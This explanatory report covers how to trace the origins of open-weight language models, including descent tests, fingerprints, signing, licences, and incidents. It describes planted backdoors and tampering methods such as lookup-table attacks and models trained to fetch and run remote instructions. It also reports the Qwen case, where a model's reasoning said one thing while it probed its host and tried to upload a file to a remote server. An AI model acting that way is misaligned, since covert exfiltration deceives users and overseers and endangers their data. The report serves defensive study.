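Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small components that respond to different patterns in the input. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, and the random starting weights influence which unit takes on which role. Finetuning adjusts the units but doesn't reorder them. The tester matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. Units in the same position usually match if one model descends from the other, whereas the matches are in random order if the models are independent.

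A random order would put every unit in its own place once in 120 times with five units, and once in about 3.6 million times with ten. A real layer has so many units that even a partial match in order is very strong evidence, and the tester can calculate an exact p-value without knowing anything about the training data.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2 7B. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related, and the test identified all 69. The p-values they list for related pairs were about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the software could represent. One of the derivatives, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used for Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, descends from Llama 2 70B.

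Such small p-values allow a very strict threshold. If a repository compared a million unrelated models with a compromised one and flagged only those with p-values below one in a billion, it would expect 0.001 false alarms. This assumes that the models have the same architecture and that the developer's training method treats all hidden units alike, as the usual methods do.

The same experiments show why testers should use the weights if they have them. By one standard measure, the outputs of CodeLlama and its parent, Llama 2, differed more than those of two independently trained models. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different starting weights to check whether similar training would cause false positives, and their tests did not flag the two models as related.

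*SELF* (2025) compares models by the singular values and eigenvalues of their weights, which describe how a matrix stretches its inputs. Its similarity score still linked a finetuned model to its original after heavy finetuning had badly damaged the model's performance.

### The order of the training data

The developer of a base model may also be able to use the order of its training data as evidence, even if the suspect model is available only through an online service. Language models remember examples from late in their training slightly better than earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so an independently trained model should not remember the examples from late in the base model's training any better than the earlier ones.

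*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a test. The developer measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each of a large sample of training examples, then calculates the correlation between these probabilities and the examples' order in training. A positive correlation indicates that the suspect was derived from the developer's model. As with Zhu and colleagues' test, the p-value is exact even if the suspect's maker used some of the same data.

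The correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A p-value of 10⁻⁸ requires about 3,100 examples if the correlation is 0.1, but about 310,000 if it is 0.01. At 64 tokens per example, that is about 200,000 tokens in the first case and 20 million in the second, which could be expensive to send to a commercial service. Comparing the suspect's probabilities with those of an unrelated model reduced the number of examples needed about tenfold.

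Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 finetuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose developers have published their training data in order. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three weakest results among the Pythia models came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also suggested that one Pythia model was mislabelled. According to its name and documentation, it was trained on data with duplicates removed, but its probabilities matched the order of the data with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

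Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely repeat this test. Developers can run it privately, and Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that they disclose the order of a harmless subset of the data, such as Wikipedia articles, so that others can verify the result. This would help if someone else had tampered with an honest developer's model, but a developer who had planted the hidden behaviour would have little reason to cooperate.

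### Which model came first

A test may show that two models are related without showing which was derived from the other, or whether both were derived from a third. The direction matters because a backdoor planted in a derivative can pass to models made from it, but not to its parent.

Horwitz and colleagues reconstruct whole family trees from the weights. They assume that the models with the most similar weights are parent and child. For models finetuned with adapters, they measure instead how complex the difference between the weights is, since an adapter can make only a limited kind of change. To find the direction, they use kurtosis, which is high when a few weights are much larger or smaller than the rest:

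kurtosis = average of (*w* − *μ*)⁴ / [average of (*w* − *μ*)²]²,

where *w* is a weight and *μ* the average weight in the layer. Kurtosis tended to rise during general pretraining and fall during finetuning, so the model with the higher value is probably the parent. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits both kinds of evidence.

The tests covered more than 500 models, mostly image classifiers. In the four main groups of 105 models, the method identified 83% to 100% of the parent–child links with the right direction. Quantizing half of the models reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The method also reconstructed the published history of five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with one mistake. However, the tester has to know whether each model came from general training or finetuning, and these experiments provide little evidence about language models.

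Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use language models and do not need the weights. The tester needs only the probabilities that each model assigns to given answers. Finetuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later derivatives inherit part of this increase. For each kind of task, the tester calculates *δ*, the average log-probability per token under the possible child minus the average under the possible parent. The score for a proposed parent is

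score = largest *δ* − max(second-largest *δ*, |smallest *δ*|).

The score is high if the two models differ on exactly one task, which is what one round of finetuning should produce. For example, suppose a company finetunes a base model on mathematics to make model A, then finetunes A on translation to make B. It also finetunes the base model on summaries to make C. With invented values of *δ*, the possible parents of B compare as follows:

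| Proposed parent of B | Mathematics | Translation | Summaries | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A (the true parent) | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Base model | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

If the tester instead proposes B as the parent of A, translation and the score both become −0.5. The method scores every pair of models this way and chooses the tree with the highest total.

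Ogawa and colleagues tested this method on 25 trees of seven or nine models each. The method identified the correct parent 74.0% of the time when they used the finetuning examples, and 55.8% when they used similar examples that the models had not seen. A method based on how often the models agreed was right 62.0% and 50.7% of the time, respectively. A random guess would be right 12.5% to 17% of the time. For the trees built on Llama-3.1-8B, the first method's accuracy with unseen examples was only 23.3%, so it is not yet dependable for an outsider who lacks the finetuning examples.

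The method was also tested under conditions that an investigator may not have. Ogawa and colleagues specified which model was at the root of the tree (they also propose a way to estimate this) and which tasks the finetuning had covered, and no model was missing from the tree. When they used the weights instead, the distances between models were enough to recover every parent–child link in all the trees, but not which model was the parent.

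Reconstructing a family tree could also help if somebody tampers with a popular model and uploads the altered copy. If a company finetunes that copy, its product descends from both the original and the copy, so a test that only detects a relationship to the original will not reveal the tampered copy's role. Comparing answers may not reveal it either, since FAB trains the tampered model to answer like the clean one. But finetuning starts from the copy's weights, so the product's weights should be closer to the copy's than to the original's. A tester with all three sets of weights could check this easily, though the experiments described here used finetunes made without tampering, so the idea needs testing.

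### Fingerprints planted by the developer

Developers can also plant a fingerprint before release, often a fixed answer to a secret prompt. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it probably descends from the developer's model. This fingerprint is in effect a harmless backdoor, so a scanner might flag it, and a user who tries to clean the model might remove it along with anything malicious.

Ordinary finetuning removes many of these fingerprints. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) compared two earlier designs with a new one after finetuning on French conversations. One earlier design stopped working on all three models tested. The other stopped working on the two smaller models but still worked 40% of the time on the largest, which had 8 billion parameters. The new design still worked every time. It uses a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's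 answers, instead of one fixed reply.

Other recent designs also last longer. Most of the fingerprints in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) survived quantization and finetuning on general instructions and medical conversations. *KinGuard* (2026) plants a body of knowledge in the model and later asks about it. Its fingerprint still worked almost every time after a fingerprinted Llama 2 7B was merged with a model specialised in mathematics, while merging quickly erased two older kinds of fingerprint. All three papers evaluate their own designs.

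A fingerprint helps only if the developer planted it before release and kept it secret. It can show that a tampered model descends from the developer's model, but not who tampered with it.

### Merging, distillation and disguise

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another model, the teacher. The student can start from its own random weights, so it may resemble the teacher in its answers but not in its weights. The table shows how the tests handle distilled models, merged models and attempts to hide a model's origin.

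| Test | Merged models | Distilled models | Deliberate disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers (Nikolić and colleagues; Stemma) | Stemma's test set includes them | Stemma's test set counts them as derivatives | Outside the scope of both studies |
| Comparing weights (Zhu and colleagues) | Can identify parts reused from another model | Count as unrelated | Can defeat the exact test, but a second test withstood the changes tried |
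| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Worked on averages of several finetunes of one base model | Not among the kinds of derivative described | Heavy damage to the model can hide the signal |
| Family trees (Horwitz and colleagues; Ogawa and colleagues) | Neither method fully handles them | Both methods cover only further training of the same weights | Neither method is designed for it |
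| Planted fingerprints | Erased older designs, but not KinGuard's | Unclear | Can defeat most existing designs |

Zhu and colleagues' second test looks for matching units before comparing the models, so it also works if somebody has rearranged the weights or changed the architecture. When they replaced individual layers with newly trained ones to try to evade the test, it still detected the relationship. The test can also identify which parts two models share, such as the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Its p-values are not mathematically guaranteed to be valid, but they appeared to be on the 141 unrelated pairs.

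Planted fingerprints are much easier to defeat. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that deliberate attacks succeeded almost every time against most existing designs, while leaving the model nearly as useful. A model without the fingerprint may therefore still be a derivative.

Whether a distilled model should count as a derivative depends on the purpose. Distillation might matter in a dispute about copying. For someone tracing hidden behaviour, a distilled model is probably a lower priority than a finetuned one, because it learns from the teacher's answers and need not inherit a backdoor that never appeared in them. But if the answers contained the planted behaviour, the distilled model could learn it, and a comparison of weights would still find no relationship between the two models.

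### From descent to harm

Descent from a compromised model is a good reason to test a derivative, but it doesn't prove that the derivative is harmful. Finetuning sometimes overwrites a backdoor, and dormant behaviour may never become active. The derivative's maker may also not have known about the problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that false positives could cause legal or reputational harm and that nobody should use Stemma's score as the only basis for an accusation.

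A derivative of a known and trustworthy parent can still be unsafe, because anyone who handled the model later could have added hidden behaviour. Defenders can use a provenance test to decide which models to examine first and which clean reference to use, but they still have to run a scanner or a trial finetuning on the derivative.

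## Signed records of origin, and what public repositories contain

Defenders would rarely need statistical tests of descent if every publisher kept a reliable record of the models it released and what it made them from. Cryptographic signatures can protect such a record from later changes, but they don't guarantee that it was accurate when it was signed.

### How model signing works

Model signing lets a user check who published a set of files and whether anyone has changed them since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, launched version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented the underlying standard two months later. They work for Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

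1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the software then writes each file's path and hash into a list called a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key that nobody else should have.
3. If the publisher uses Sigstore, a free signing service, the service ties the signature to an account such as a company login and enters it in a public log. The publisher can watch the log for signatures that somebody else has made in its name.
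4. After downloading the model, the user's software computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

In the last step, the user has to specify whose signature they expect, so the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* take a claimed identity as well as the files. Publishers can also sign with their own keys or certificates, without Sigstore.

Changing even one byte of a file, including a 15-gigabyte file of weights, produces a completely different hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. An attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or roughly 10⁷⁷, to make a malicious file with the same hash as the original.

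The table shows what happens when a user checks a download for the laboratory's signature.

| Event | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Somebody changes one byte of the weights after signing | Fails |
| Somebody replaces the chat template | Fails if the manifest includes the template |
| Somebody adds a script to the package | Fails if the software rejects files missing from the manifest |
| An uploader alters the model and signs it under another name | Fails, though it would pass for a user who expected the uploader's name |
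| A thief signs an altered model with the laboratory's account | Passes, but leaves an entry in the log if the thief used Sigstore |
| An employee poisons the training data before the laboratory signs | Passes |

In the last case every hash is correct, because the laboratory hashed the poisoned model. The signature makes later changes to the model detectable, whether or not the model contains a backdoor.

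Adoption has been patchy. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that two model catalogues, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, had built in the standard by July 2025. HiddenLayer describes the same two as "actively adopting" it, so their support may still have been incomplete. Sigstore's signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was labelled "alpha" when it was released that October. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an analysis for the security company Trend Micro, Verma and Patel write that publishers rarely sign models and that a signature does not always cover the weights or the software a model depends on. They want Hugging Face and GitHub to enforce signing. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA were still advising companies on what to do with unsigned models.

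### Recording how a model was made

A signature identifies the finished files. The publisher can sign further statements to show how the files were made. In the GitHub discussion *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the developer ralphbean describes how three kinds of record could share one format, called in-toto: the model signature, a provenance statement, which describes how the publisher built the model, and a bill of materials, which lists the datasets, base models and software that went into it.

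Each statement can refer to other files by their hashes, which links the records into a chain. For the medical model in the earlier example, the chain might look like this:

| Signed by | Files produced | Made from | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Model A | Text collection T | Training |
| Small company | Model B | Model A and medical questions M | Finetuning |
| Hobbyist | Model C | Model B | Quantization to 4 bits |

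If investigators later found a backdoor in model A, anyone holding model C could follow the hashes back and learn that C might be affected. If the medical questions turned out to be poisoned, the same records would show that B and C, but not A, needed checking. Hashing the training data would also help against attackers who buy web domains listed in a dataset, because a replaced page would no longer match the recorded hash.

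The chain's accuracy depends on what each signer chooses to write. A company could leave the poisoned dataset out of its statement or name the wrong base model, and its signature would still be valid. Outsiders can check the quantization step because it follows a fixed rule, so anyone with model B can repeat it and compare the result with model C. Finetuning is harder to repeat exactly, because small differences in hardware and software can change the weights, and the company may refuse to share its data. A provenance test could still confirm that B descends from A, but not that the company used only the data it listed.

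An AI bill of materials, or inventory, is mainly useful after somebody discovers a problem. In 2022, for example, attackers published a malicious package that imitated a component of PyTorch, the software many developers use to train models. The package sent data from the computers that installed it. A company with an up-to-date inventory could look up which of its systems used the package. According to Verma and Patel, the AI version of SPDX, a widely used inventory format, already covers a model's name, version, authors, datasets, origin and software dependencies. They propose adding hashes of the weights, a history of finetuning and the results of tests for triggers.

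Test results would be worth adding if the record states who ran the tests and on which files. But Verma and Patel also warn that these inventories are poorly suited to detecting backdoors. An inventory can be complete and accurate even when one of the components it lists has been poisoned.

The inventory must also cover more than the base model. Cisco notes that a model's tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), synthetic training data or reward signals can come from other organisations' models, and that a model can also learn from another model acting as its teacher. Someone who trained a new model on a compromised teacher's answers could truthfully leave the base-model field empty.

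### Provenance before behaviour

Scovetta (2026) announced the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper on 16 October 2026 in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The paper is for companies that run open-weight models themselves, and it sorts the risks into five categories and 30 narrower types. Help Net Security quotes its advice to "establish provenance before behavior".

This order is practical because test results apply only to the files tested. If a company spends a month testing a model and then installs a fresh download, it cannot rely on the results unless it can show that the two copies are identical. Comparing hashes takes minutes, and behavioural tests cannot replace it because a model altered with FAB could pass them.

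However, knowing who made a model does not reveal what they intended. F5 Labs, the research arm of a network security company, notes that developers of open-weight models seldom disclose their training data and that users have no guarantee that the training process was sound. A valid signature solves neither problem. It does make publishers easier to hold responsible, since they cannot plausibly claim that the files came from somebody else, and this may deter some sabotage.

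A model's country of origin is an even weaker guide. The newsletter author siliconsandstudio points out in *The Model You Downloaded* that a buyer who rejects models by country can still install a backdoored adapter from a domestic supplier. Rejecting Chinese models would also exclude much of what people use. They accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year, according to Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, cited in CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*.

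Microsoft and NVIDIA consider provenance insufficient on its own. They tell companies to record an unsigned model's integrity as an unresolved risk, to keep watching for altered versions and newly reported weaknesses, and to maintain controls such as input filters and access limits that they can update faster than the model. While signatures are rare, recording the risk is more realistic than rejecting every unsigned model. But if nearly every model a company uses has the same unresolved risk, recording it won't help the company decide which models to examine first.

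The two companies have since worked on model behaviour. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), on 1 December NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools for evaluating models and training them to be safer. The company Artificial Analysis also uses the risk categories from the October paper in its public safety leaderboard, which tests models with harmful and legitimate requests. The leaderboard should help buyers compare ordinary safety, but a model with a rare trigger or a dormant behaviour could still score well.

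### How complete the public record is

Most models on Hugging Face have no signed chain of statements about their origin, so users depend on the uploader's description. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues found that more than 60% of models named no base model, though some of those may be originals.

A complete record of origin becomes less likely with each step in the supply chain. If 40% of derivatives named their base model and each uploader decided independently, a model three steps from the original would have a complete record in only 0.4³ = 6.4% of cases. Without that record, a user would also have trouble working out which licence terms carry over.

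Records can also be wrong, as with the Pythia model that was apparently mislabelled, presumably by accident. This single case does not show how often such errors occur. An attacker, however, has reason to write a detailed and convincing description, so a well-documented model is not necessarily safer.

### Malicious files found in repositories

In spring 2026 an uploader calling itself Open-OSS imitated Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI had just released for removing personal information from text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the copy reproduced OpenAI's description almost word for word but added instructions to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and other files.

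The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated these figures to make it look trustworthy, so they are not a count of victims. Hugging Face disabled the repository. Researchers at HiddenLayer then found six more repositories that used a similar script and whose names suggested versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and other well-known models.

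The harm came from the script rather than the model's weights, so none of the weight scanners described earlier would have caught it. A signature would have helped only users who checked that OpenAI was the signer, because Open-OSS could have validly signed its own files. The script also fetched its instructions from a public website, so the attackers could change what it did without altering the repository or any file's hash.

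Verma and Patel cite a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Some model files can carry code because Pickle, a format long used to store weights, can run commands as soon as someone opens the file. Users can avoid this particular problem by choosing formats that store only numbers. F5 Labs warns that a repository's own scans do not guarantee safety.

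JFrog's figure should not serve as an estimate of how many models have backdoors in their weights, because a search for malicious code provides very little evidence about planted behaviour. Defenders still do not know what share of the models in a repository is compromised, and they need that number to calculate a scanner's precision.

### Backdoors built by security researchers

In the following cases, researchers planted the behaviour themselves to show that it was possible.

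| Researchers | Cost or size of the change | What the altered model did | What failed to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, July 2026 | Under $100 and about an hour | Wrote code that would let outsiders run commands on the user's machine | No detection test described |
| ProjectDiscovery, October 2026 | Under $50 | Leaked a project's credentials when it saw the trigger | 50 ordinary tasks, all handled correctly |
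| Pillar Security and Fujitsu, 2026 | 0.019% of the model's parameters | Complied with 47.8% to 64.0% of harmful requests when the trigger was present | Any check limited to the model's main weights |

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for Semgrep, found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones, according to Digital Trends. Her finding is relevant to FAB because the FAB experiments used only small models, although it concerns behaviour that was active from the start.

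ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* focuses on "abliterated" models, which somebody has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. People download them because they differ from the original, so comparing their hashes with those of Alibaba's or Meta's release doesn't help. Even versions without hidden behaviour fail the comparison. The user can only ask who altered the model and whether to trust them.

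As with the fake Privacy Filter, the harmful instructions were on a website, and the model had learned only to fetch and run them. Whoever controlled the page could change the attack months after a company had tested and signed the model. Restricting which sites an agent can reach would block this only if the rules were strict, because the page was on GitHub, which many companies allow.

ProjectDiscovery's claim that "almost nothing you run today would notice" is reasonable for benchmarks and ordinary company software. It is less convincing for specialised scanners, because the trigger was a fixed phrase learned from poisoned examples, the kind of backdoor Microsoft's scanner was designed to find. The test also used only 50 ordinary tasks, so it could have missed a failure rate of up to about 6% on such tasks.

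Alongside their main weights, some newer models have a large table of learned values that they look up as they read. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by changing only the parameters that feed this table's contents into the rest of the model. Without the trigger, the altered model complied with at most 0.9% of the harmful test requests.

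A defender who verified only the main weights would find them unchanged. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the altered parameters are in the same files as the rest of the model, so hashing complete files would reveal the change. If another design distributes the table separately, the signed manifest has to include it. The attack by Fogel and colleagues is therefore a good argument for signing everything a model needs to run. They also supply a tool that detects this tampering before the model loads, but they did not study how an attacker might evade such a check.

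AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* demonstrated the same backdoor in five open-weight models, adding it to each with one small finetune. The backdoor's trigger was a concept rather than a phrase, so defenders had no fixed string to search for.

These experiments show that planting a backdoor takes few resources, but they do not measure how often criminals do it. Most of them come from companies that sell security products and so have an interest in publicising the danger. Stealing passwords with an ordinary script, as in the Privacy Filter case, may be easier than planting a backdoor.

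### The Qwen upload attempt

The closest thing to a suspected backdoor in a widely available model became public on 26 October 2026. Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to CNA, the model instead inspected the machine it was running on and tried to send a test file to an Alibaba server in Beijing, although its written reasoning had indicated that it would not. Cohere's test environment blocked the connection.

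Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. It occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At exactly that rate, a tester would have to observe about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service handling ten million actions a week could have 100 attempts in that time.

Outside researchers quoted in The Indian Express article *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* offered an innocent explanation. They said Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if many of these tasks stored files on the company's servers, the model could have learned to do the same. They also criticised a follow-up test in which Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it fill in the address.

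The security company Check Point examined this in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) by replaying the moment 64 times. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the replays produced 52 different addresses, some of them invalid. This makes a fixed, planted destination less likely. But Wes notes that each replay began after the model had started writing the command, so the test could not measure how often the model would try to send something in the first place.

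Wes concludes that the evidence supports a finding of unsafe action but does not prove a backdoor, and recommends against giving the model broad freedom to act until somebody has investigated further. That seems right, because a company can block an upload without knowing why the model attempted it. Cohere published its raw test records, and one sceptic who studied them found no confirmation of a backdoor, according to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*. Even a valid signature from Alibaba would not settle the dispute, which is about what Alibaba's training did to the model.

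### Dormant behaviour in public use

There appears to be no publicly documented case in which finetuning a publicly available model switched on behaviour that an attacker had planted in it. The malicious files on Hugging Face do not involve dormant behaviour, and neither does the Qwen case, since the model behaved as it did without any finetuning by Cohere. According to siliconsandstudio, no public evidence establishes a backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model.

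The absence of known cases is less reassuring because people have not looked for them. Scans for malicious code cannot detect dormant behaviour, and a signature check would only confirm that the user has the publisher's files. To find cases, somebody would have to quantize and finetune many public models and compare each with a clean reference. If 300 models chosen at random all passed, and the tests were good enough to catch every case, the share of affected models would probably be below 1%. A repository of a million models could still contain nearly 10,000 affected ones.

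## Licences, legal duties and the cases that tested them

Signatures and inventories are voluntary, so a derivative's maker decides how good its record of origin will be. Licences and laws can require some of this record-keeping. A licence sets the conditions for using, changing and sharing a developer's model, and many licences also set conditions for derivatives.

### What the licences require of derivatives

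The most common licences for open-weight models come from ordinary software. MIT and Apache 2.0 let people do almost anything with a model, as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notices. Apache also requires them to mark the files they changed. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found open-source licences like these on 61.5% of models on Hugging Face. Another 12.1% had a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which forbids certain uses.

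Some developers write their own terms. The table compares the software licences with a RAIL licence from BigScience (2022), a research collaboration, and with two company licences, one from Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E* page and one from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3's weights on that page in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, the model was the largest open-weight model so far, according to Feng (2026) in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*.

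| Duty of someone who shares a derivative | MIT or Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 | BigScience RAIL | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep notices and licence text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name the base model | No | Yes, in the derivative's name and in a "Built with Llama" label | No | Only in very large products |
| Mark the changes | Apache only | No | Yes | No |
| Pass on use restrictions | None to pass on | Yes | Yes | None beyond obeying the law |
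| Make a separate agreement | No | Companies with over 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out | No | Large companies that sell access to models |

Any agreement covering a derivative must include BigScience's restrictions as an enforceable term. The restrictions are broad enough to prohibit harmless projects. One forbids medical advice, so the small company in the earlier example could not have built its medical model on a base with this licence. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, points out that people must make the restrictions enforceable but do not have to enforce them, and that the licence does not make clear who could.

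Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and whose total revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months must reach an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Any commercial product that has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither duty applies to internal use, or to companies that get the model through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

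### Which terms help to trace a compromised model

If investigators found a backdoor in a popular base model and wanted to warn everyone who had built on it, Meta's naming rule would help the most, because a search for "Llama" would find the derivatives whose makers had followed it. The rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, and BigScience's definition of a derivative includes distilled models. Tests that compare weights would miss most of these models.

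However, none of the licences in the table requires the maker to name the exact files used. Meta's required notice gives the name "Llama 4" but not which of the two Llama 4 models the maker used, or whether they started from Meta's own files or a copy that someone else had altered. A BigCode licence comes closer to what investigators need, because anyone who shares a modified model under it must document the changes at least as well as the original developer documented the model. This duty would be far more useful if it also required the hash of the base model, which would be almost no extra work for an honest developer.

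BigScience's licence also requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. This is the closest any of these licences comes to a product recall. It would help if the developer had released a repaired version, but would do harm if the latest version were the compromised one.

The separate agreements have a commercial purpose, but they would also give Moonshot a list of large hosts that it could warn about a fault. The licence does not oblige Moonshot to warn anyone. Meta, Moonshot and BigScience supply their models "as is", without any warranty, so a company harmed by hidden behaviour would probably have to rely on general law to recover its losses.

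### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026, the AI coding company Cursor released a model called Composer 2. Financial Express reports that the company advertised it as offering "frontier-level coding intelligence" and published strong benchmark results, but did not mention that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Within hours, a developer known as Fynn inspected a response from Cursor's service and found the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Fynn described Composer 2 as essentially Kimi K2.5 with extra reinforcement learning. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, confirmed that it had started from an open-source base. He said the base accounted for about a quarter of the total training computation and Cursor's own training for the rest, so the two models scored very differently on benchmarks. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, named the base as Kimi K2.5, called the omission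 "a miss" and promised to name the next model's base from the start.

Moonshot said it was proud to have provided the foundation and confirmed that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company.

The standard licence for Kimi K2.5 would seem to have required Cursor to display a label. Willison (2026) traces the rule to Kimi K2 in July 2025, with the same thresholds of 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, and K2.5 kept it. Cursor's annual revenue had recently passed $2 billion, or about $167 million a month, roughly eight times the threshold. But a commercial agreement can replace the standard terms, so the missing label does not prove a breach. K3's licence now explicitly exempts customers of certified partners from the label requirement. A company in Cursor's position could therefore build on K3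 through such a partner and comply without telling its users.

A user discovered the origin of Composer 2 because Cursor had left a revealing name in its software. A company that wanted to hide the base model could easily have changed that name. Outsiders could not examine the weights, because Cursor offered Composer 2 only through its own product. They could examine the weights of Reflection-70B, which its maker marketed as a breakthrough in September 2024. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that people compared those weights with other models' and found that the claims did not hold up.

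Nobody has suggested that Kimi K2.5 contained a backdoor. If it had, Cursor's customers would have had no reason to think a warning about Kimi applied to Cursor. The case also doesn't show how many other companies don't name their base model, because successful concealment goes unreported.

### How often the terms get lost

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg compared the licences of parent and child models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). The licences differed in 14.98% of 320,065 pairs, or about 48,000. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial terms to looser ones. When derivatives of Google's Gemma changed licence, they most often switched to Apache or MIT, although Gemma's terms require people to pass on a copy of Google's agreement.

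Documentation also shrinks along a chain of derivatives, leaving an investigator less to read at each step. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's description was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives had a description containing words such as "automatically generated".

Licence terms are also lost when a model becomes part of an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined 362,424 links between models and the software projects that used them, and judged that the project's licence conflicted with the model's in 35.5% of them. Among projects using models with AI-specific licences, the category that includes licences with usage restrictions, only 0.4% had an AI-specific licence themselves.

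The 35.5% figure counts apparent conflicts, some of which may not be breaches. It fell to 3.2% when the researchers applied the European Commission's compatibility rules for software licences, because those rules do not cover AI-specific terms. Most of the conflicts involved a project with a permissive licence that used a model with an AI-specific one. But these model licences often let a project license its own code differently as long as it includes the model's terms, and a project that only downloads the model when it runs may not be distributing it. The researchers also estimated that choosing another licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts, which suggests that developers were more often careless than deliberately breaking the terms.

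Model publishers usually fail to meet even the simplest duty, keeping the notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled as MIT, Apache or the similar BSD licence and found that 95.8% lacked the licence text and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. When a model had both, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept the notice. If these rates held for every model, a complete notice would reach the application in about 18 cases out of 10,000.

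In the same audit, 74.2% of the applications on GitHub had complete licence documents of their own, a higher share than for models on Hugging Face. Some of the difference probably comes from the habits and tools on each platform, and Hugging Face could narrow it by checking for a licence file when somebody uploads a model.

### When EU law treats a modifier as the provider

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever puts it on the EU market. The provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

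Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third as much computation as training the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations (about 3.3 × 10²²), or a third of 10²⁵ for the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

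Very few finetuners will reach this. The computation needed to train a given model grows roughly in line with the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on about 13 trillion more. A company that finetuned it on 100 million tokens would use less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. (A company based in the EU could not lawfully do even that, because Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to multimodal Llama 4 models from EU companies.)

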